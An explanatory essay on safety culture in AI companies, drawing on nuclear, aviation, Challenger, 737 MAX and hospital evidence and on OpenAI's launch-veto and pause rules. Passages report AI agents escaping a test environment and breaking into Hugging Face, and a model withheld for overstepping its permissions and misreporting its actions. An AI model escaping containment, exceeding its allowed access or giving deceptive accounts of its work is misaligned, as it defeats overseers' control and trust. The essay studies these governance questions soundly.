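# Building a safety-first engineering culture in AI teams that mix disciplines: what the evidence shows

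## What safety culture means and what counts as evidence

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger in practice. The term comes from nuclear power and has since spread to aviation, rail, construction and medicine. In a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), safety culture shows in ordinary decisions, such as whether an engineer who finds a fault in a model two days before launch reports it, who hears the report, and whether the launch is delayed. AI products usually come from cross-functional teams of engineers, designers, lawyers and experts in the field where customers will use the product. A safety culture has to work across all of these professions, which differ in training and in what they recognise as a hazard.

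Most of the safety practices an AI company could adopt, such as protecting staff who object and reviewing incidents without blame, come from older industries. Researchers have run very few controlled tests of them in AI companies. Anyone trying to build a safety culture in an AI company, or judge whether one exists, therefore has to rely on evidence of uneven quality, much of it from nuclear reactors, construction sites and hospitals.

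### Origin of the term

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) first used the term "safety culture" in its report on a meeting that reviewed the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body whose director general INSAG advises, held the meeting in Vienna that August (IAEA, 1986). The term spread through the nuclear industry before INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). *Safety Culture* describes it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention their significance warrants, "as an overriding priority".

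INSAG's members expected everyone who read their description to reply that they did all this already. Nobody can observe a questioning attitude directly, so INSAG proposed to judge attitudes by their visible effects and attached a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. It also held that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. Both points apply to an AI company with a full set of written safety policies.

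### Related terms

*Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter in a National Academies report on American aviation, uses the organisational theorist Edgar Schein's three levels of culture: visible artifacts, such as who gets promoted; the values an organisation professes; and the assumptions its members share so completely that they seldom put them into words. An AI company's published safety principles are professed values. If its engineers all assume that a launch date never moves, they will usually act on that shared assumption when it conflicts with the principles. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) gives a small example of how culture affects behaviour. In an interview, a systems engineer complained that other engineers might hold back details from a safety team because they thought its members were not "technical enough".

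Safety climate is what staff say at a given moment, usually in a survey, about how much safety matters at work. A team building an AI model might agree in a March survey that its manager would accept a delay for safety, then find out in launch week that she won't. The National Academies committee warned that such surveys capture culture only at a surface level.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors, ask questions and object without being punished or humiliated. On a team that has it, a new engineer can say that he accidentally trained a model on its test questions, which makes its excellent scores worthless.

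Just culture means that an organisation punishes reckless acts but not honest mistakes. An engineer who installs an outdated content filter by mistake helps to work out how that could happen, while one who knowingly switches off monitoring to meet a deadline faces discipline.

Normalization of deviance happens when people gradually come to treat a breach of safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI development with past disasters, takes the term from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. In an AI company, it might begin when a team uses a written exception to launch a model that has failed one safety test. Nothing bad happens, and by the fourth such launch nobody writes an exception.

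A high-reliability organisation does dangerous work with far fewer accidents than its hazards would suggest. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) lists the five principles that researchers attribute to such organisations. Staff learn from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They distrust simple explanations of a failure, watch daily work closely for threats, and keep correcting errors so that they do little damage. They also defer to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. An AI company that followed these principles would investigate a single odd action by an AI agent even if it harmed nobody, and would let the engineer who knows the logs best overrule a director about what the action meant.

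### From a practice to less harm

A practice makes an organisation safer by changing what people do, so that they catch more hazards and less harm results. Any of these steps can fail. If a company gives its safety reviewers access to training logs, the reviewers may never open the logs, may open them and miss the problem, or may find it and fail to get anyone to fix it.

Few studies follow a safety culture intervention all the way through to injuries. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one that does, an experiment Dov Zohar published in 2002. For eight weeks, supervisors learned what share of their conversations with workers had concerned safety, and their managers kept telling them that safety came first. That share rose from 9% to 58%, and workers' earplug use rose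 from 25% to 73%. Both gains were still there five months later. Injuries fell significantly in the experimental group and rose in the control group.

The same review includes a study by Schwatka and colleagues in twenty construction companies. After a training session of two and a half hours, supervisors understood safety leadership better and intended to practise it more. The researchers found no measurable change among the workers and did not measure what the supervisors did. Studies of safety culture usually go no further than what people say they do or intend to do. The reasons are mostly practical. Questionnaires are cheap, and serious accidents are so rare that a single company may need years to record enough to compare.

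### Ranking the evidence

Kinds of evidence differ in how well they separate the effect of a practice from other influences. Controlled trials do this best. Researchers randomly choose which teams adopt the practice, then compare the results. The random choice tends to even out other differences between the groups.

A before-and-after comparison comes next. Researchers measure an organisation, introduce the practice and measure again. This can be nearly as strong as a trial if it includes a comparison group that did not adopt the practice, as Zohar's experiment did. Without that group, researchers cannot separate the practice's effect from a general trend.

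Correlation is weaker evidence, because it only shows that two things occur together. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) surveyed American children's hospitals and had usable results from 25 of the 95 invited. Hospitals with higher scores for culture of safety had lower odds of serious harm (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95). Neither the overall high-reliability score nor the leadership score was associated with harm. Good culture may have protected patients, but it is just as possible that staff rate the culture higher in hospitals where little goes wrong.

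Interview studies rank lower still as evidence of effect, since they record what people believe about their own workplace. They are much more useful for finding out why a practice failed. A trial can show that hazard analysis changed nothing in a company, but a consultant interviewed in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* gave a possible reason, complaining that some organisations do it mainly to placate newer recruits.

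Accident inquiries come last because investigators study a single case, chosen for its bad outcome, and already know how it ended. They rarely look at organisations that behaved the same way and had no accident. The Chernobyl inquiry, which gave safety culture its name, shows the risk. In 1986 Soviet experts told the Vienna meeting that operators had broken a series of rules. INSAG's members found this plausible and, as the IAEA later acknowledged, did not try to construct any other explanation. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) revised parts of that account. The first report had treated blocking the emergency cooling system as a violation, but the chief engineer was allowed to authorise it, and had. Because of their design, inserting the control rods could also increase the reaction at first in part of the core. INSAG stood by its general conclusions, and still saw an absence of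 safety culture in eleven hours of operation with the cooling system blocked. But anyone who read only the 1986 report would have been misled about who was at fault.

This order reflects only how well the evidence shows cause and effect, not how relevant it is to an AI company. A good trial about earplugs may be less useful to the company's managers than a dozen frank interviews with people who do their kind of work.

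### Research inside AI companies

Most of the existing evidence comes from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of responsible AI work, meaning work inside companies on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. The team started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They included only peer-reviewed papers that gathered evidence from people in industry about AI in particular. The search ended in August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers of the kind under review, so they know the field from experience and have some stake in it.

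Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Twenty-eight used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some studies combined methods. Three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and two were controlled experiments.

The studies drew heavily on participants from the West. By the review's main count, 130 studies included people from the United States, 62 included people from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only 9 included anyone from Asia. (A later passage gives a much lower American share, about 38%, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure, but the studies lean towards the West on either count.) Most of the studies also concern older, predictive kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind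 among the places that researchers should study next. This is a serious gap for people who work at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

The studies do support a change over time. Before about 2022, people in industry often did not know that fairness or transparency concerned them, and the work fell to individual enthusiasts. Later studies describe dedicated posts, regular testing and routine documentation. In 2023, Vaast re-interviewed the 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Deng and colleagues add that awareness does not always lead people to prioritise these concerns in day-to-day work. Overall, this literature is informative about what people in AI companies know and say they do, and fairly informative about what gets in their way, but it contains almost no evidence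 on whether any practice reduces harm.

### The FAA's review of interventions

Studies of safety culture in other industries get further along the chain. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, Congress required the FAA to monitor safety culture, and Beckel and colleagues reviewed what an organisation can do when its culture turns out to be poor. They gathered peer-reviewed studies from 2001 to 2025 and sorted them by the ten traits of a good safety culture in an IAEA model. They found no interventions for two of the traits, a questioning attitude and sound decision making. This gap matters for AI because people often have to question a result before anyone knows what danger to look for.

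The better evidence concerns the daily behaviour of supervisors. Besides Zohar's experiment, the review describes a later one by Zohar and Polachek in a metal fabrication plant. Supervisors received feedback from their workers in two sessions six weeks apart, and scores from outside safety auditors then rose only in the group whose supervisors received it. The evidence for training is more doubtful. Mullen and Kelloway sent managers in healthcare organisations to a half-day workshop on safety leadership, a workshop on general leadership, or neither. Employees whose managers had taken the safety course rated the safety climate higher than those whose managers had no training, but not significantly higher than those whose managers had taken the general course. Perhaps better management helped, with or without the safety content. In a study of nursing homes, training supervisors to support their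 employees' family lives improved compliance with safety rules after six months, but the gain had disappeared after twelve.

Safety programmes can work, fail or do damage. At the Union Pacific railroad, workers observed one another and exchanged feedback without blame, workers and managers analysed the results together, and managers learned to promote safety without discipline. Risky behaviour fell by 80%, and derailments and incidents by 81%. A similar programme at an Amtrak site changed nothing. It had no measurable goals, and its organisers had kept supervisors and managers off the steering committee, so employees did not know who led the programme. Pousette and Törner gave a four-hour course on planning meetings at three of six Swedish construction sites. The safety climate improved at the other three sites but got worse at those that received the course, possibly because workers took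 the meetings for a drive for efficiency. Two of the sites that received the course had also just had layoffs and changes of management, which makes such a small comparison hard to interpret.

Based on these studies, Beckel and colleagues recommend combining several methods, involving employees in the design, keeping leaders visibly committed and fitting the programme to the workplace. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is moderate at best. They acknowledge that many of the studies had no control group or no objective outcome measure, that few followed people for long, and that journals favour positive results. When a programme combines five elements, as many of these did, nobody can tell which ones worked. None of the interventions they describe took place in an AI company.

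### What the hospital programmes prove

Hospitals have already made large-scale attempts to adopt a safety culture from other industries. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, presented commercial aviation and nuclear power as models and wrote that no hospital or health system had yet achieved consistent excellence throughout. Many programmes followed. Morales and colleagues searched for studies of the programmes' results from 2016 to 2025 and found that eleven of 3,305 records met their criteria.

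Lyren and colleagues studied 32 American children's hospitals that trained their staff in high-reliability principles. Between 2012 and 2015, the recorded rate of serious safety events fell 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days. The study had no control group, so we cannot tell whether the training programme caused the drop. Medicine may have improved everywhere in those years, the hospitals may have joined after an unusually bad spell, or staff may have begun to classify events differently.

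A comparison group can change how effective a safety programme appears. Sawyer and colleagues studied the hospitals and clinics that the US government runs for military veterans, comparing 18 facilities that began a high-reliability programme with 121 that had not yet done so. The teamwork score rose by 4.87 points in the programme group and 4.41 in the comparison group over the same period, so the programme accounts for at most the difference, less than half a point. The score for openness about errors rose more in the programme group (4.95 points against 3.25), and the score for just culture rose slightly there while it fell in the comparison group. Staff in the programme also reported more safety events. Yet serious safety events did not differ significantly between the groups, and adverse events rose a little in the programme group while they fell in the comparison group.

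The culture scores changed, but there was no measurable change in serious harm. Serious events are rare, so 18 facilities may be too few to reveal a modest improvement. Adverse event counts also depend on people reporting them, so a hospital where staff report more honestly can appear more dangerous. An AI company that starts a reporting scheme should expect its incident count to rise at first and should decide beforehand how it will interpret the increase.

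### Whether the lessons transfer to AI

Sceptics argue that AI lacks the conditions on which older safety cultures grew. A safety culture needs some agreement about what to guard against. People who run hospitals, railways and reactors know roughly what the dangers are, but specialists disagree about which risks from AI matter most. Crews and surgical teams keep danger in mind through drills and checklists, but research on new models involves few tasks that repeat closely enough for a checklist to help. Feedback is also poor. A controller's mistake shows within minutes, whereas many of the feared harms from AI are rare, lie in the future or fall on people outside the company. The field also took its habits from universities, which prize openness, and from start-ups, which prize speed. A practice that does not fit can do harm, because staff who fill in forms that catch no problems learn that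 safety procedures are for show and start to skip the useful ones too.

The reply comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions among machines, people and organisations as well as to broken parts. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the field has dealt for decades with harm from systems that software partly controls, and draws seven lessons for AI from the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies Leveson's work to current research on AI safety. On this view, poorly understood hazards are not new, since many past accidents happened while every component worked as its designers intended. Kroll and colleagues give an AI example, a model that allocated extra medical care in the United States using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Its developers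 were worried about bias but missed that Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were.

Kroll and colleagues also offer a precedent from the software industry for a safety-like culture in fast-moving work. Large internet platforms are complex and change constantly, yet they stay online nearly all the time. Their engineers practise site reliability engineering, which includes written reviews of failures and an "error budget". Management agrees in advance how much downtime it will tolerate, and once a service has used up that allowance, delaying new launches becomes acceptable.

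The precedent answers only part of the objection, because an outage is visible at once and costs the company money, which provides the feedback that sceptics find missing in AI. Kroll and colleagues concede that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulators. It seems best to judge separately whether each practice will transfer to AI. Practices that depend on counting frequent, similar events are likely to transfer poorly. Those that deal with rank, fear and deadlines have a better chance, because these affect people in an AI company much as they affect people in a cockpit. Even within aviation, a practice that suits one setting may not suit another. Beckel and colleagues note that "near miss" means different things in air traffic control and aircraft maintenance, which makes off-the-shelf reporting schemes unlikely to work.

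Kroll and colleagues, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. The warning applies to every practice a company might borrow. In their view, culture makes certain acts possible and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but does not guarantee that people will perform them, and its elements have no predictable effect on risk. They rely mostly on accident histories, which rank low as evidence, but the contrast between Union Pacific and Amtrak fits what they say. Particular practices are still worth testing. Zohar's feedback to supervisors was a definite procedure with measurable results, though managers also kept telling those supervisors that safety came first.

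Their example of how a borrowed practice can become an empty formality is the official critic, whose job is to argue that a system will fail. In experiments on teams, an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know that the dissent is only a procedure. A critic inside a company needs independence, access to information and protection from retaliation. The company must also agree beforehand that certain objections are decisive, or the critic will have to negotiate each one with people who want to launch.

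## Giving safety staff the power to delay a launch

A company that wants certain objections to be decisive needs written rules about who may stop work and who may overrule that decision. The rules are short and can be drafted in a quiet month. In launch week, with a date announced and customers waiting, people tend to treat any gap in the rules as permission to go ahead.

### What a company has to decide

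A company needs rules for who may stop a training run as well as who may stop a release, because a model can cause harm before any customer has used it. Staff may have to halt a model in training within minutes, so whoever is on duty needs the power to do it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a rule of this kind in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

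The company must then decide who the person with this power reports to. If a safety lead's boss is responsible for the launch date, the lead has to ask for a delay from someone who would miss a target because of it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends a reporting line insulated from deployment timelines. A chief executive is responsible for more than one launch, but faces pressure from investors and competitors. A board committee is less exposed to deadline pressure, but is also less familiar with the test results.

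Safety staff can be wrong, and needless delays have downsides too, so most companies will want someone to make the final decision. Barkett and colleagues would not give that authority to the managers under pressure to ship. If those managers can override an objection on their own, the safety lead can only advise them.

Companies also need a record of when leaders override a safety objection. Barkett and colleagues want companies to document each objection, answer it in writing and pass it up a separate chain of management. A written answer shows who accepted the risk and lets the company check later which of the rejected warnings came true. Without such records, nobody can say how often leaders overrode objections.

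Pay and promotion rules can undermine safety staff's power to delay a launch. If a product manager's bonus depends on an October launch, a safety lead who holds the model until December costs that manager money. If promotion committees count shipped models, an engineer who spent three months showing that a model should not ship gets no credit for that work. A company can count a justified delay as finished work and remove launch dates from the targets of anyone with a say in the safety decision. The case for both changes rests on reasoning about incentives, not on trials.

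### How the burden of proof moved before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seals called O-rings in its solid rocket boosters had become too cold and stiff to hold back hot gas. Engineers had known for years that the seals eroded in flight and had openly documented it.

But the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat each return as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, describes how the agency rationalised the damage with a model that wrongly showed a margin of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so every eroded seal was a warning. Managers also wanted frequent launches to justify the shuttle's cost, and this launch had already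 been delayed several times.

The night before the Challenger launch, with the forecast below freezing, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a postponement. NASA's managers pushed back until Thiokol's own management approved the launch. In principle, someone had to show that a shuttle was safe before it flew, but Barkett and colleagues describe how the engineers instead had to prove that it was unsafe. They could hardly do so, because no shuttle had launched in such cold. The lack of data weakened their case for a delay, when it should have been a reason to stop the flight.

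Vaughan found that the people who authorised the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe. But Feynman reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions over the whole programme.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Boeing, the burden moved through a series of design changes. When Airbus announced its A320neo, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or modify the 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and if regulators certified the modified plane as a 737 variant, airlines would avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. The modified plane had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate.

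MCAS began as a minor system that would act only in rare conditions, when the nose pitched steeply upwards. During development, Boeing gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In effect, anyone who objected had to show why one more change made a familiar aircraft dangerous, and nobody was required to prove the aircraft safe with all the changes combined. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and both crashed.

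The FAA should have been the outside check, but Boeing employees acting as the agency's authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis. Some of the agency's own engineers also objected to how the certification was being done, but their managers overruled them, as a Congressional investigation later found.

Barkett and colleagues draw both histories from inquiries and books written after the disasters, so the histories show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident.

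### SUBSAFE and the separation of technical authority

The US Navy set up its SUBSAFE programme in 1963, after the loss of the submarine USS Thresher, to keep submarine hulls intact. SUBSAFE separates technical authority from responsibility for the schedule, so the manager who has to deliver a submarine on time cannot approve departures from the safety standard. At NASA, by contrast, safety engineers reported to the same chain of management that was under pressure to launch, according to Barkett and colleagues.

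The Navy has not lost a single SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began. *Reflections on safety* contrasts this record with the loss of the USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified because of schedule pressure and weak commitment to the new programme. The contrast rests on very few losses and has no comparison group, and submarine design and crew training may have improved in the same decades. SUBSAFE also certifies hulls against a standard that engineers can inspect, while an AI company's technical authority would often have to rule on a model whose faults nobody can yet measure well. The division of roles should still transfer to AI companies, since it requires only that the person who judges the risk is not responsible for meeting the launch date.

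### What managers ask about

Engineers can't learn from written rules what their own manager wants to hear. In two controlled experiments, Zohar improved workplace safety by giving supervisors feedback rather than by adding rules. Workers apparently judged what mattered by what their supervisor brought up. If an AI team's manager asks every morning whether the evaluations are finished but never asks what they found, the team can conclude that finishing them matters more than the results.

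These studies took place in industrial workplaces, where an observer can easily see whether someone is wearing earplugs, but no one can see an engineer decide not to mention an odd test result. The supervisors managed daily work rather than deciding whether to launch a product, so the results are more relevant to team leads than to chief executives. A company could test the idea on itself at little cost. It could record the share of questions in launch meetings that concern safety, give that figure to the managers of some randomly chosen teams, and compare how many problems those teams and the others report before release.

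### Whether AI companies are already drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that the process behind Challenger is already at work in AI companies. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on disasters:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like friction, and gradually moves the burden of proof onto those who urge caution.
- **False assurance from prior success** is the habit of treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
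- **Structural secrecy** arises when the division of labour and the reporting lines keep a warning from people who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding anything.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens as a regulator and an industry get used to cooperating, until the regulator relies on trust where it used to check.

These mechanisms have reasonable support in older industries. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found them in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. However, the review covered studies that had applied the idea of normalized deviance, and researchers who set out to apply an idea are likely to find examples of it.

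The evidence about AI companies is much thinner. The paper cites four works for its claim that the burden of proof has already shifted there: a 2014 book on superintelligence, a theoretical model of an AI race, a 2018 article on the rhetoric of racing and a 2025 paper on collaboration between laboratories. None is a study of launch decisions. For its suggestion that the findings of red teams (people who attack a model to expose its faults) may lack the authority to change outcomes, the paper cites two 2022 papers on how to do red-teaming.

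Resignations are better evidence of structural secrecy, since several safety researchers have said publicly why they left. People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff, but they may know things that others cannot say. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that earlier quiet months had given anyone false assurance that it was sound.

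The claim about oversight has the strongest support, because the companies' public safety frameworks show that the companies write, apply and enforce the rules themselves. But "erosion" describes the FAA, which had independence to lose, better than it describes AI companies, which have mostly judged their own models from the start.

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", and that the same facts fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. Their paper therefore gives good reason to look for drift but does not show that it has happened. To tell the two apart, they propose looking at what prompts a company to change its safety rules. A learning company would change them in response to new information about danger, while a drifting one would loosen them in response to competitors' moves.

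### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. It can find the safeguards insufficient, but it cannot stop the release. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. The group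 commits to keeping its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

Only the board of directors has power over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board may reverse them. The strength of this check depends on whether the committee hears of a disagreement before or after the launch.

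OpenAI's rules on records are better. It promises to document the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore find out by asking that leadership had overridden the group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, adds that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. OpenAI also has to write down why it considers a risk acceptable and what might make that judgement wrong. This is close to the written answer that Barkett and colleagues ask for. They also call for an authority to halt that managers under pressure to ship cannot override, which OpenAI's rules do not provide.

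The power to delay a launch also depends on having people to do the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Pledges to pause

A pledge to pause settles part of the decision in advance by fixing the conditions under which work will stop. Such pledges were common in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

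Outside reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which reported the finding, also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to read the companies' own documents alongside the grades.

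OpenAI's documents partly support the reviewers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 framework dropped that limit and allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. To relax them, it must rigorously confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change adds no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its actual work. A clause that a competitor's move can trigger looks like drift by the test Barkett and colleagues propose, even with sensible conditions.

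The framework kept one strict rule, that OpenAI halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August and on 3 September released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the Critical level.

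OpenAI reported that the pause caused great expense and delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It had also acted on new information about danger, which fits learning better than drift. But the halt was partial, since some work on Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, but on 18 August it was still only planning the revision. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough to proceed. Even if it judged honestly, the pledge constrained it less than the word "halt" suggests.

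Anthropic took a different position that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company considered its safety measures strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for the whole industry to slow down. After Anthropic's stock market debut, he said the company would not speed up the training and release of models until it was confident enough of their safety and of human control. As reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, this promise sets no threshold and does not name anyone who must be convinced. Leaders of both companies justify continuing by citing the medical and scientific advances they expect and the risk that if the US slowed down, China would overtake it. These arguments have some force against one company pausing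 alone, but they do not justify letting the executive who wants a launch settle a safety objection.

### The launch OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI withheld the model because it fell short on safety. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, explained that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of its permissions and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

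That same week David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced that he had quit. In an essay in *The Atlantic* he wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hardworking, but that as the company "sprints from one launch to the next" it was not taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also reports a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this reply concerns safeguards rather than pace, which was Robinson's main complaint.

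The cancellation is some evidence against his criticism. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model should have been a major improvement at working without human help, and OpenAI gave it up anyway. Neither of the two evaluations falls under the three kinds of capability that the Preparedness Framework tracks most closely, so the company seems to have stopped the launch on its own judgement, not because a threshold required it.

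The cancelled launch is weak evidence about who holds power, though. A veto is tested only when one person wants to launch and another wants to wait, and the press accounts do not establish that anyone at OpenAI disagreed. OpenAI also gave up less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and two more GPT-6 models had come out the week before. The same decision would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had been a model behind its rivals with nothing else to sell. We also can't tell from one cancelled launch how many others should have been cancelled. Robinson's account is limited too, since he is one person describing a company he chose to leave.

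Cancelling a release does not stop a company from using the model internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that companies often run their most powerful models in-house without the safeguards they apply to public versions. OpenAI has begun to close this gap. Before letting staff use GPT-6 Astra, it ran an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, which is where Thiokol's engineers needed it, although OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on the rules.

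In November, Axios reported a split between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic over how fast to develop AI and whether people can keep control of it, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions. Some experts thought people could keep control even if capabilities grew sharply, while others wanted to pause training new models. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to journalists, so the interviews cannot show how many staff hold each view. However, they do suggest that both companies currently have the kind of disagreements a veto is meant to settle.

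### Signs that a veto exists only on paper

The last ten launches can reveal more than the policy about whether safety staff have the power to delay a launch. If safety staff delayed none of them and nobody recorded an override, they may have had no objections, or they may have stopped raising them. Asking them privately which launches they wanted to delay usually shows which explanation is right.

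When a company announces a launch before the safety review has begun, the reviewers are in the position of Thiokol's engineers and have to prove danger against a deadline. The timing of changes to the criteria also matters. If the company moves a threshold a week before a model would have crossed it, the change deserves a written explanation, and a competitor's launch is a poor reason for it.

A team may have a good reason to launch under a waiver once, but if it cites each waiver as precedent for the next, waivers have become routine. A list of waivers and who signed each one will also show this pattern.

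The later careers of people who delayed releases may be the most informative evidence and the hardest to gather. If the last person to hold up a release now works on something unimportant, or has left, colleagues will have noticed, and the next reviewer with doubts about a model will remember it, regardless of the official policy.

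## Making it safe for staff to object

Most people who notice a fault in a model do not have the power to delay its launch. They can only report it to someone who does, and few will if they expect to lose their job over it or think nothing will change.

### Why people stay silent

Fear is the best-known reason staff stay silent. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and most recalled a problem they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Many were afraid of looking like complainers or troublemakers. Others expected punishment, or thought speaking up would be pointless. Staff at frontier AI companies can also have a lot of money at stake, because much of their pay is in company shares.

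The belief that objecting is pointless can come from experience. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October. Citing *The New York Times*, they said that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models in testing, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. These employees needed a rule that obliged someone to investigate the warning and defend the answer, because a promise not to retaliate would not have solved their problem.

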